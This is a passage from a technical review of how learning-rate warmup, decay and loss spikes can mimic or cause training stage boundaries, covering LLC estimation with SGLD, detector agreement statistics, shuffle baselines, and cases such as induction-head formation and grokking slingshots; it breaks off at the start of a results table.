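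A learning-rate decay can imitate the pattern that researchers look for. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a small grid world. Its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, fell in steps while the LLC estimate rose in steps. Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the LLC, predicts this pattern for Bayesian learning, since more data favours solutions that are more accurate but more complex. The agent's route also changed visibly at each step, which is further evidence for the stages. Without such a check, a falling loss and a rising estimate in a run with a learning-rate decay could both come from shrinking jitter.

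A learning-rate decay can also raise the LLC estimate by about as much as a change of solution does. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) lists exact values for a tiny network that has to fit six features into two dimensions. When the network moves from a solution that represents five features to one that represents all six, the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048 and the LLC rises from 7 to 8.5, because three more weights have to take particular values. If a decay lowered the loss by the same 0.021 by removing excess loss in steep directions, an estimate at an nβ of 67 would rise by 1.4.

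Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not local minima, although the definition of the LLC requires them to be. They find it surprising that the procedure works far from a minimum, and report stable estimates as long as the tether is strong enough. They suggest that the estimate may be the LLC of a different function, one that has a local minimum at the current weights.

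The combined formula suggests that the estimate is stable because a stronger tether shrinks it. A stronger tether raises r towards 1, and the factor 1 − r then pulls the whole estimate towards zero. It never turns a negative contribution positive, because the excess loss counts for slightly more as r grows. On real loss surfaces, which are not quadratic, a strong tether does also stop the sampler from moving into a different valley. But a smooth curve with a strong tether is weak evidence that the checkpoints were near minima.

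Cai measured how far off the estimates can be by training five small networks to classify handwritten digits, using plain SGD at a constant η of 0.01 and a sampler with an nβ of 10,000. The estimate averaged −15,513 before training, so the samples had a loss about 1.55 below the checkpoint's. It was −3,161 after one epoch, became positive between epochs 8 and 9, and reached 373 at epoch 100.

Cai then reused the same samples but subtracted the lowest loss on the sampler's path instead of the checkpoint's loss. The resulting estimate fell throughout, from 235 after epoch 1 to 117 at epoch 40 and 91 at epoch 100. So whether the curve rose or fell depended on the baseline, in runs without schedule events.

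Cai's alternative avoids the baseline by multiplying the variance of the samples' loss by (nβ)². A slope moves this version in the opposite direction from the usual estimate. On a loss that only slopes, the usual estimate is −(nβg)²/γ and the variance version is +(nβg)²/γ. The variance version is much less sensitive in steep directions. With a curvature of 10 and an excess loss of 0.06, the usual estimate drops by 4.0, whereas the variance version rises by only 0.06. If the two versions move apart at a schedule event, a change in excess loss is probably the cause.

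The variance version has its own weakness, because the random choice of evaluation batches adds variance. At epoch 40, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw figure. After Cai subtracted it, the curves reached a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28–39%, while the raw figure kept falling. Both the corrected and raw figures stayed sensitive to the width of the tether.

### How large a shift schedule events cause

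A shift in the estimate is visible only if it exceeds the sampler's noise. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues give a standard deviation of 4.2, apparently between repeated estimates at the same checkpoint rather than between training runs. At an nβ of 67, an excess loss of about 0.06 in steep directions would lower the estimate by 4.2, and if nβ was really 148, an excess loss of 0.03 would be enough.

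In *IMU-1*, the best final decay lowered a language model's loss by 0.063 compared with no decay. That is almost equal to the threshold at an nβ of 67, but the comparison is loose because the regression model's loss is a squared error. Random noise in the regression data sets a minimum loss of 0.125, so an excess of 0.06 would be about half that minimum. Hoogland and colleagues' reported results don't show whether the excess was ever that large. At the language model's nβ of 22, a drop of 0.063 would raise the estimate by at most 1.4.

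Smaller shifts may also be detectable, because stage studies smooth the LLC curve over many checkpoints. Averaging 16 independent estimates would cut the noise from 4.2 to about 1, and an excess of 0.016 would then be enough. Hoogland and colleagues also restart the sampler with the same random numbers at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve further.

The choice of nβ matters much more than any of this. At the theoretically recommended value for 50,000 examples, a loss drop of 0.063 in steep directions would raise the estimate by about 290. At Cai's value of nβ = 10,000, the same drop would add 630, more than the whole estimate at the end of training. Raising the temperature, which lowers nβ, reduces this error but also raises the curvature γ/(nβ) below which the estimator undercounts. Weakening the tether γ to compensate makes it easier for the sampler to escape.

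The number of boundaries depends on the shape of the shift. A short learning-rate decay during a flat stretch would produce a plateau, a rise and another plateau, so Hoogland and colleagues' method, which looks for flat points in the LLC curve, could report a boundary at each end of the rise. A checkpoint saved during a spike that raised the loss by 1 could lower the estimate by as much as 67. If the curve was otherwise rising, the dip would add two points of zero slope, one just before the fall and one at the bottom. Few checkpoints coincide with a spike, but under Adam a spike would also reduce jitter afterwards, which would raise the estimate until the average of squared gradients has decayed.

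### When the sampler fails

Even at a true minimum, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the sampler. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with extra random noise in each step. With step size s, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ½s(nβh + γ) and adds noise of variance s. Like gradient descent, the sampler therefore has a stability limit. At the regression model's settings, it diverges in any direction whose curvature exceeds about 199.

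The estimate is too high even below the limit. Large steps widen the sampled distribution, so a direction with a curvature of 100 contributes 1.0 instead of 0.5, and one with a curvature of 180 contributes 5.2. Cai confirmed the effect in a one-weight valley with a true LLC of 0.5, where doubling the step size raised the estimate from 0.528 to 0.555.

The learning rate can therefore also affect the LLC curve through the steepest directions. After a tenfold cut from η = 0.1, the sharpness of a network trained with plain gradient descent at the edge of stability climbs from 20 towards 200. If a researcher applied the regression model's sampler settings to every checkpoint, the LLC estimate would rise slowly, then steeply, and then diverge. For networks trained with Adam, the raw sharpness does not follow η in this way, so the effect would be harder to predict.

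Hoogland and colleagues illustrate three ways the sampling can fail: the chains diverge, they are too short to converge at the chosen step size, or the sampler is held too weakly near the checkpoint and moves to a region of lower loss, which lowers the estimate. For the regression run, they tuned their settings on the final checkpoint and then checked some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can diverge on earlier checkpoints.

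To check for steps that are too large, Lau and colleagues recommend estimating how often an exact sampler, which accepts or rejects each step according to its numerical error, would accept the steps. The step size is about right if the sampler would accept 90–95% of them. They also recommend waiting until the loss along the chain is flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean that the local learning coefficient is seriously underestimated.

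Neither check guarantees a correct answer. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD estimates have no theoretical guarantee of convergence and that calibrating them takes a lot of work when the true value is unknown. Its exact method works only for models with two weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on linear networks with known LLCs. Samplers that adapt their step size to each weight did better than plain SGLD, and some runs produced no estimate.

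*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) found that estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude with γ and the sampler's step size. Studies therefore keep the settings fixed and compare only relative values. This is sensible, but if a schedule event changes the curvature, settings that gave accurate estimates before the event can give poor ones after it.

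### Measurements at different learning rates

Lau and colleagues also tested the effect of the learning rate by training ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 for 30,000 steps at five constant learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2. They used five random seeds for each rate and estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps. Higher learning rates gave lower LLCs and better test accuracy, as did smaller batches and higher momentum. The researchers conclude that these settings push training towards simpler solutions.

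The excess loss probably explains little of the difference at the end of training. It cannot lower the estimate by more than nβ times the training loss, which was practically zero by then in most runs. Curvature is a more serious rival explanation, partly because the sampler's chains ran for only 3,000 steps. At the listed step size and the recommended temperature, the variance of the samples along a direction with a curvature of 0.1 would reach only about a quarter of its full value, compared with more than 90% at a curvature of 1. A flatter network would therefore get a lower estimate even if its true LLC were the same, and the true LLC of ResNet18 is unknown.

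Lau and colleagues chose one group of sampler settings for each set of runs and removed negative or divergent estimates by hand. They say these estimates were rare and only widened the error bars. A study of training stages would need to remove estimates more carefully, because failures that cluster around a scheduled learning-rate change are informative.

Each of these runs used a constant learning rate, so they do not show what happens when η changes during a run. A cut in η reduces the excess loss and lets the sharpness rise, and both raise the estimate. If a lower η also leads training to a more complex solution, the true LLC rises too. We therefore cannot tell from the direction of the change whether it is an artifact or real.

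### Drift without a transition

An LLC curve can also move a lot without a transition. A post on an online research forum describes a test with a toy network that compresses several features into two dimensions. With one standard setting and 20 random seeds, only about a quarter of the runs showed the textbook plateau followed by a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2.00. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

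The author then varied the sparsity, which is how often the input features are zero. At a sparsity of 0.3 the network keeps just two features, so there is nothing to compress and no transition, yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much over training as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The estimate also missed the emergence of features at around step 700, well before the rank jumped, and registered only the jump.

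This is a forum post about a very small network, and it reports neither the learning-rate schedule nor the sampler settings. The comparison is also not quite fair, because changing the sparsity changes the size of the loss and its gradients, and therefore the slope term in the estimate. The drift could come largely from checkpoints that were far from a minimum, as in Cai's digit classifiers. Even so, the test is a reason to compare any LLC change at a proposed boundary with the same estimator's drift in a run without a transition.

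## How much agreement a shared event can create

A schedule event can change the loss, the sharpness, the output trajectory and the estimated LLC at about the same step. If two detectors both report a boundary there, the strength of their agreement as evidence of a true boundary depends on how often each one reports boundaries at true boundaries, at schedule events and at steps with neither.

### An invented run with 100 windows

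The numbers in this example are invented. A run of 10,000 steps is divided into 100 windows of 100 steps. Three windows contain a true stage boundary, three others contain a schedule event, and the other 94 contain neither. Each of two detectors marks 60% of the windows with a true boundary, 80% of those with a schedule event and 2% of the rest. Within each type of window, the detectors mark independently of each other.

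Three earlier sections explain why the rate for schedule events is high. "How the learning rate limits curvature, from warmup to decay" covers the sharpness, "Why the loss and the output trajectory bend when the learning rate changes" covers the loss and outputs, and "Why the local learning coefficient moves with the learning rate and with spikes" covers the LLC.

| Type of window | Number | Expected marks from one detector | Expected joint marks |
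|---|---|---|---|
| True boundary | 3 | 1.80 | 1.08 |
| Schedule event | 3 | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| Ordinary | 94 | 1.88 | 0.04 |
| All | 100 | 6.08 | 3.04 |

Each detector marks about 6.1 of the 100 windows, and both mark about 3.0 of the same ones. If the detectors placed their marks at random, they would share only 6.08²/100, or 0.37. The agreement is eight times what chance would produce, yet only 36% of the shared marks are true boundaries, compared with 30% of the marks from one detector alone.

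Without the three schedule windows, 49% of one detector's marks are true, compared with 97% of the marks that both detectors make. The second detector therefore helps a lot in a run without shared events but adds almost nothing in a run with them.

A detector is 30 times as likely to mark a true boundary as an ordinary window, but only 0.75 times as likely to mark a true boundary as a schedule event. Each agreeing detector multiplies the odds of a true boundary over each alternative by these factors, so agreement quickly rules out ordinary windows but never rules out schedule events. With a third detector that has the same rates, all three agree on about 2.2 windows, and the share of those that are true boundaries falls back to 30%.

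The fall depends on the choice of 60% and 80%. If these two rates are swapped, a second detector raises the true share from 39% to 63%, still far below 97%. A detector that responds differently to schedule events helps much more. If it marks 60% of true boundaries but only 2% of schedule events, 93% of the marks it shares with one of the original detectors are true.

### The same arithmetic in engineering

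Safety engineers met this problem when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled how such versions fail together. In the review *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini set out the result. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies, and two versions fail together on a random input with probability

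(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the invented run, θ is the probability that a detector marks a window. The squared mean of θ is 0.0037 and its variance is 0.0267, which add up to the joint rate of 0.0304. Differences between windows therefore account for about 88% of the agreement, and the formula gives the same result whether a boundary or a schedule event causes those differences.

Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs. One version fails with probability 0.0058, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability 0.0000336. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. They also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Joint failures were far more common than independence would predict, but systems that took a majority vote of three versions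 were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions.

For versions written by different methods, the covariance between the two methods' failure probabilities replaces the variance. The covariance is smaller if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Two detectors with entirely different formulas can still have a high covariance if the same windows trigger both.

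Reliability engineers call a joint failure with one cause a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat redundancy. The beta-factor model, one of several they cover, measures the problem as the share of a component's failures that affect all the redundant components at once. In the invented run, each detector makes about 4.3 false marks and has 2.0 of them in common with the other, so the equivalent share is 46%.

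Medical statisticians face a similar difficulty when they have several diagnostic tests but no certain diagnosis to check them against. Latent class analysis estimates each test's accuracy from the agreement between tests, usually assuming that the tests err independently given the patient's true status. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* simulated a dependence between two tests, which raised their agreement from 0.82 to 0.87 and biased the accuracy estimates.

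The bias would be severe for the invented detectors. Fitting the simplest version of this model to the expected marks of three of them gives an estimate of 5.6 boundaries, with each detector finding 73% of the boundaries and falsely marking 2% of the other windows. The estimate wrongly includes most of the schedule events as boundaries, but the fit is perfect, so the mistake could not be detected from the marks.

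### What a silent detector shows

A third detector's lack of response may or may not rule out an artifact as the cause of a joint mark, depending on how that detector normally behaves. The following table covers windows that both original detectors marked, so the true share before consulting the third detector is 36%.

| Third detector marks | True share if it also marks | True share if it is silent |
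|---|---|---|
| 60% of boundaries, 80% of schedule events | 30% | 51% |
| 2% of boundaries, 80% of schedule events | 1% | 72% |
| 60% of boundaries, 2% of schedule events | 94% | 18% |
| 2% of both | 36% | 36% |

A null result from the third detector weakens the artifact explanation only if schedule events usually move that detector. If the detector responds to stage boundaries but not to schedule events, a null result makes an artifact more likely. If it responds to neither, a null result is uninformative.

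In the regression network of Hoogland and colleagues, Hessian statistics missed three of the four LLC boundaries. This is not yet evidence against a schedule artifact, because a change in the learning rate might not have moved those statistics. The Hessian trace responds weakly to the learning rate, and under Adam the raw sharpness does not follow it. Testing this would require changing the learning rate in a similar run and checking whether the Hessian statistics move.

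### Why shuffled boundaries are the wrong baseline

Researchers usually test whether two series of events coincide more often than expected by chance by shuffling the event times. *CoinCalc* (2016), a software package for such tests, keeps the number of events in each series and draws their times uniformly at random. If two detectors mark six windows each and share three, only about 0.2% of shuffles would give an overlap that large. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the detectors are unrelated, but it doesn't show why they are related.

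Two detectors can pass the same test on a run with no true boundaries. If the three boundaries in the example are replaced with ordinary windows, each detector marks 4.3 windows on average. The two detectors have an average of 1.96 marked windows in common, about ten times the 0.19 expected from shuffling. When each detector marks four windows and two of them match, the p-value from shuffling is 0.007.

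Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, compared floods with epidemics in each country from 1950 to 2009. About 20% of epidemics followed a flood within a month, and more than 50% followed one within 12 months. Both rates were above the shuffled baseline. They caution that floods and epidemics in tropical countries have a shared driver, since both cluster in the rainy season, so the 12-month match could come from unrelated events in successive seasons. They propose extending the method to condition on a third series of events, which for a training run would be the list of schedule events.

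Their formula also shows how fast chance agreement grows with the matching tolerance. If one detector has made N marks and a match may fall in any of m windows out of 100, a random mark from the other detector finds a match with probability

1 − (1 − m/100)^N

With six marks, the probability of a match by chance is 6% if it must fall in the same window, 17% if neighbouring windows count, and about 50% if it may be up to five windows away. Donges and colleagues recommend simulation when there are few marks or the tolerance is wide, as here.

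A wide tolerance also weakens the evidence in the invented run. Suppose a mark counts as confirmed if the other detector marked anything within five windows, the six special windows are far apart, and only a mark in a boundary's own window is true. Then 28% of confirmed marks are true with schedule events and 65% without them, down from 36% and 97%.

Artifacts of the same event may match only under a wide tolerance. In the earlier example, where the learning rate is cut at step 8,000, a slope detector applied to the sharpness marks step 8,000 and a level detector marks about step 8,400. The two marks agree only if the tolerance is at least four windows. Researchers who widen the tolerance until their detectors agree may therefore be counting delayed responses to one event as agreement.

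### Baselines that keep the schedule fixed

A better baseline shuffles each detector's marks separately within the 3 schedule windows and within the other 97. The expected overlap is then 2.4²/3, or 1.92, in the schedule windows and 3.68²/97, or 0.14, elsewhere. The total, 2.06, is about two thirds of the 3.04 joint marks, and the excess comes from the true boundaries. In the run without boundaries, the baseline gives 1.96, exactly the number of joint marks the detectors produce.

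This is an instance of a general method that *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (2023) describes as resampling the data while holding a chosen statistic fixed, which is valid whenever the null hypothesis specifies how to resample. Here the null hypothesis is that two detectors have nothing in common except their response to the schedule. In genome research, the choice of baseline can decide the result. In one comparison in *The Genomic HyperBrowser*, a simple baseline gave low p-values for the overlap of two kinds of DNA segment, while baselines that preserved more of the genome's structure gave no clear evidence of an association.

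The schedule windows have to cover the aftermath of each event as well as its first step. Sharpness can climb for 900 steps, or nine windows, after a learning-rate cut. If the baseline treats only the first window as special, the other eight can produce joint marks that look like discoveries. The schedule windows also have to include batch-size changes and any loss spikes in the step-by-step log.

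A cosine decay has no single event to hold fixed, so a method from neuroscience suits it better. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* describes a test for nerve cells, whose electrical spikes can coincide merely because both cells are more active at the same time. The test shifts each spike of one cell by a small random amount, which destroys precise coincidences but preserves slow changes in activity. Applied to detectors, small shifts would preserve the tendency of both to mark more windows early in training. But they would also destroy the precise coincidences at the end of a warmup, so the test would count these as genuine agreement. Jitter therefore cannot replace fixed schedule windows when the learning rate changes abruptly.

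*Monte Carlo testing* (2026) shows that a shuffle test can produce far too many false positives if it allows only some rearrangements. Shuffling within window types is safe, because two such shuffles in a row are also a shuffle within types. Limiting how far each mark may move can cause the problem, because two shuffles with a limit of five windows can move a mark by ten. The paper fixes this by combining two random shuffles, each limited to half the distance.

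Financial economists compare an event with ordinary periods. In *Past is Prologue*, Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024) examined studies of how news affects the share prices of different kinds of firm. In 2019, the link between a firm's investment level and its share return was significant at the 5% level on 49% of all trading days, including the day of a lunar eclipse. Standard tests at the 1% level had false-positive rates of up to nearly 50%, because other news on the same day affects similar firms alike. Grouping firms by industry still left rates as high as 34%. Cohn and colleagues recommend testing whether the link on the event day is unusual compared with earlier days.

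In a training run, detector agreement at a schedule event should be compared with agreement at other schedule events, because detectors rarely agree in ordinary windows. If two detectors agree at 64% of learning-rate changes made while the network's abilities are constant, their agreement at the end of a warmup would be unsurprising even without a stage boundary. Neither this comparison nor a fixed-schedule baseline can reveal a true boundary in the same window as a schedule event. Finding one requires changing the schedule, as described in "Experiments that separate an artifact from a stage boundary".

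### Spikes, schedules and repeated seeds

If the three shared events are loss spikes at random steps instead of schedule events, the figures for a single run stay the same, and only 36% of the joint marks are true. The two cases differ when researchers repeat the run with another random seed, which changes the initial weights and the data order. Suppose the true boundaries recur in the same windows, and researchers accept a boundary only if both detectors mark it in both runs. With random spikes, 91% of the accepted boundaries are true, because spikes seldom hit the same window twice. With schedule events, the true share falls from 36% to 24%, because the events recur in the same places and the detectors respond to them again.

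Some spikes vary between runs. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs of a 111-million-parameter language model gave nearly the same final loss at most settings, except at the highest constant learning rate, where the training loss sometimes spiked at various points in the run. But a spike that follows a schedule's rising phase (see "Catapults and loss spikes: causes, course and what they leave behind") may recur at similar steps in every seed, and repeating the run with different seeds would then give less protection against confounding.

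Comparing runs across many seeds can expose accidents of a single run. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied late jumps in test accuracy in a network of 12,000 parameters. Changing the number of processor threads, or switching from CPU to GPU, reversed a sixth of the outcomes for the same seed. Three explanations drawn from single runs no longer held when the study compared matched runs over many seeds.

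Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence about timing, because a shared setting can fix when an event happens. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on answers from a lagging copy of itself. At learning rates that made the reward collapse, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch of answers. The time of collapse scales as 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The collapse was real, but running more seeds at one learning rate would not have shown this dependence.

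*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports the same three phases of learning in six runs with different seeds, and concludes that they are not an artifact of one initialization. That is right, but every run used a 750-step warmup followed by a linear decay, so the runs can't show whether the schedule contributed to the phases. Hoogland and colleagues found very little variation between five seeds of their regression network, which would be expected whether the data or a shared schedule determined the stages.

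Larger collections of runs have the same limit. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends the Pythia language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarizes the phases found in those runs, the first of which lasts from roughly step 1,000 to step 10,000. A warmup lasting 1% of the run would end near the start of that phase in every seed. The curriculum study also varied the order of the training data and found phases common to all orderings, but it fitted one statistical model to all the runs together, which gives them a common set of phases by construction. Only varying the schedule between runs, for example by giving each seed a different warmup length, would separate the timing of the phases from the timing of the warmup.

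## When a learning-rate event causes a real change

Suppose researchers vary the warmup length across runs and find that a phase of learning always starts soon after warmup ends. The schedule then determines when the phase starts, but the phase can still be real, because a change in the network's computation is a stage boundary whatever causes it. For example, learning to copy phrases is a stage boundary even if it happens only after warmup.

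### Induction heads after a warmup

Qu and Liu's induction-head experiment is a small example. Their two-layer transformer had 12 attention heads per layer and was trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. To test each checkpoint, they fed it a random sequence of 10 tokens repeated five times and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The model's induction score was the highest value among all heads, and guessing gives a score of about 0.1.

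Runs at different learning rates need a common measure of training progress, because a larger rate moves the weights further per step. Qu and Liu used the accumulated learning rate, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, so one step at 0.1 counts as much as ten steps at 0.01. They trained three runs, each at a constant learning rate, until the sum reached 3, which took 50,000 steps at 0.00006, 5,000 steps at 0.0006 and 500 steps at 0.006. The induction score stayed low in all three.

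They then put a 100-step warmup in front of each rate. Induction heads formed at 0.0006, but not at 0.00006 or 0.006. They still did not form after 5,000 steps at 0.006, an accumulated rate of about 30. Among the warmup lengths tried at 0.0006, 100 steps gave the fastest formation. The accumulated rate cannot explain the effect of warmup, because a linear 100-step warmup to 0.0006 adds up to 0.03, compared with 0.06 for 100 steps at the full rate, and this difference is 1% of the total accumulated rate.

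Adding a cosine decay after the warmup had little effect. Heads still formed at 0.0006 and still failed to form at 0.006. This is more surprising than Qu and Liu suggest. They expected it because they thought decay barely changes the accumulated rate, but a cosine decay to near zero roughly halves it, from 3 to about 1.5.

This evidence comes from a blog post presented as an early exploration. It covers one small architecture and three learning rates spaced tenfold apart, with no repeated seeds reported. A constant rate of 0.0003 or 0.001 might have worked, as might longer runs. Hoogland and colleagues' language model formed induction heads at a constant 0.001, but only after step 8,500, when its accumulated learning rate was already 8.5. The two models differ in architecture and data, so the comparison is rough.

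Induction heads can also form abruptly under plain gradient descent. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified two-layer transformer that predicts an item's label from a list of item–label pairs. They proved that gradient descent from zero weights can change this network's weights in only 19 directions, and their experiments showed that three of these make up the induction head. The three grow in a fixed order, and the time until the head emerges is proportional to the square of the context length. Their proof of the timing assumes a fixed learning rate, so the sudden drop in the loss can happen without a learning-rate change.

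The timing in more realistic models also depends on settings other than η. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared 35 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads formed after a number of updates close to

574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C is the context length in tokens. Their own runs covered a billion tokens, with a peak rate of 0.0005, a warmup over the first 1% of the run and a cosine decay. The number of warmup steps therefore changed with the batch size. At a context length of 1,024, the warmup lasted about 2,440 steps with batches of 4 and 19 steps with batches of 512, while the formula puts head formation at about 4,700 and 780 steps. A 128-fold change in warmup length went with only a sixfold change in timing, so the end of warmup did not set the date in these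 runs.

Aoyama and colleagues used one peak learning rate for all their own runs, so those runs cannot show whether the number of updates or the accumulated learning rate is the better measure of training progress. Accumulated learning rate does not account for the growth of the weights. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures training time with an effective learning rate that does. Weight decay keeps the weights small and this effective rate high, so two runs with the same accumulated learning rate can have made different amounts of progress.

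In Qu and Liu's runs, warmup may allow induction heads to form rather than trigger their formation. Kosson and colleagues found that Adam's first updates are too large. Without warmup, these updates may push the network into a state from which heads form slowly or not at all. Qu and Liu did not test this. If this is right, a detector could fire well after step 100, and a search for schedule events near the step where it fires would miss the schedule's role.

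### What a network learns during decay

Learning-rate decay is harder to judge, because it lowers the excess loss whether or not the network learns anything. Researchers disagree about whether a lower learning rate also lets the network learn patterns that large steps prevent it from learning.

You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, argued that lowering the learning rate causes a real change in what a network learns. They built a dataset with ten categories, each with 10 simple patterns and 100 complex ones. Half of the examples contained only simple patterns and the other half only complex ones. An image network learned the simple patterns quickly, and when the learning rate dropped, most of the gain in accuracy came from the complex patterns. In runs at constant rates, smaller rates learned more of the complex patterns, and a small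 constant rate reached about the same accuracy as the run with decay. The network therefore needed a low learning rate rather than a drop in the rate, and the schedule determined when the rate became low. When 10% of the data was made noisy, starting at a high rate helped because it kept the network from memorizing the noise.

You et al. also rejected the older view that decay merely stops the weights from oscillating. When they trained with full batches, decay brought almost no benefit at any epoch. With small batches, a run at a constant rate never reached the accuracy of a run with decay. But both results fit the excess-loss formula. Full-batch training has no batch noise for decay to remove, and with small batches at a constant η, the jitter never disappears in all directions at once.

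Their test on real photographs is also inconclusive. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and cut the learning rate twice. Accuracy was 54.0% before the first cut, 69.3% after it and 75.9% after the second. They then reused the frozen features on other datasets. For every point gained on ImageNet, accuracy on a set of everyday objects rose by 0.37 points after the first cut and 0.33 after the second. On sketches, it rose by 0.02 points after the first cut and fell by 0.06 after the second. They concluded that the network learns more specialized patterns after each cut. But most of these differences are small, and accuracy becomes harder to raise as it nears its ceiling.

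Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proved that learning-rate decay can trigger new learning in at least one setting. Their data contain noisy patterns, which are easy to fit but take many examples to learn well, and clean patterns, which take few examples but need a nonlinear classifier. In their informal version of the result, 20% of examples contain only noisy patterns, 20% contain only clean ones and 60% contain both.

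With a large initial η, a two-layer network first learns the noisy patterns from the 80% of examples that contain them, and learns the clean ones only after η falls. With a small η from the start, the network quickly fits the clean patterns. It then learns the noisy ones from only 20% of the examples, because it already classifies the examples that contain both correctly. This network does worse on new data.

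Li and colleagues found a similar result when they added a small, easily memorized patch to CIFAR-10 images. A network trained with a small learning rate memorized the patch immediately, while one trained with a large rate ignored it until the rate dropped. A detector that fired at that drop would have found a real change, because the network then began to use the patch.

Weight averaging gives evidence for the opposing view, that learning-rate decay mostly reduces jitter. Averaging the weights along a constant-rate run cancels much of the jitter without further training, so if the averaged network does as well as one trained with decay, the decay probably caused little learning. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (2023) found that a suitable learning-rate schedule approximately reproduces the effect of averaging. Averaging mostly removed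 the fast-changing part of the loss and had little effect on the slow-changing part.

However, averaging does not fully replace decay. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaged checkpoints closely track a run with a faster decay, but that replacing the decay with averaging gave consistently worse results across a suite of training benchmarks, even after heavy tuning. The remaining gap could come from learning during the decay. It could also arise because, as *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* points out, decay changes the path of the weights, while averaging only smooths an already noisy path.

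An advantage that appears during learning-rate decay can also come from earlier in the run. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* compares runs with and without weight decay. The run with weight decay learned faster early on but accumulated more noise, which hid its advantage. When the learning-rate decay took up 30% of the run, the noise had time to fade, and the run with weight decay finished with a lower loss. A detector that compared the two loss curves would place the change where they cross, long after the learning that caused it.

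In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), the best shape of learning-rate decay depends only on how the effect of earlier noise fades, not on the function the model is learning. The theory uses scaling laws derived for kernel regression, in which the features never change, so it cannot represent a decay that causes the model to learn new features.

In large language model training, the data often change along with η, as in the MiniCPM runs, so a new ability may come from the data rather than from η. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* calls better data during the decay a key characteristic of warmup-stable-decay training. Its decay runs used 100 billion tokens from a separate, high-quality corpus while η fell to a tenth of its earlier value.

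Decay can therefore let a network learn patterns that noise was blocking. The evidence comes mainly from datasets built for the purpose, and it is unclear how often this happens in language models.

Learning rates can affect what a network learns even when the loss does not show it. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter language models at several learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the original models. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) found that some large initial rates made image networks concentrate on a subset of the useful features, and that the networks still did so after further training at a small rate.

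### Slingshots and late jumps in test accuracy

Loss spikes can also accompany real changes. Grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect, often comes with repeated late spikes called slingshots. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 450,000 parameters on division modulo a prime number. They used Adam without weight decay and kept η constant after ten warmup steps. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but its accuracy on unseen examples began to improve only after step 100,000.

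After the network had fitted the data, training went through repeated cycles. In each, the last layer's weights grew quickly while the network's features barely changed. Then the training loss spiked, the curvature along the update peaked, the weights stopped growing and the features changed rapidly. Accuracy on unseen examples typically jumped at about the same time. Loss, curvature and outputs would all indicate a boundary at the spike, and it would reflect a real change in the network.

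Thilak and colleagues saw grokking almost only at the onset of slingshots. Raising Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ removed the slingshots, and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 updates. A larger ε also shrinks Adam's updates when gradients are tiny, so this does not prove that slingshots cause grokking. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that networks can grok without slingshots.

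Liu and colleagues traced these spikes to rounding errors, but in their modular-division run, test accuracy stepped up with each spike and eventually reached 100%. They suggest that each spike pushes the network out of its current low-loss state and training resumes elsewhere on the loss surface, which would mean that rounding errors caused a lasting gain in ability.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed the spikes with a corrected loss formula. They compared it with the standard loss on arithmetic tasks:

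| Task and setting | Test accuracy with the standard loss | Test accuracy with the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
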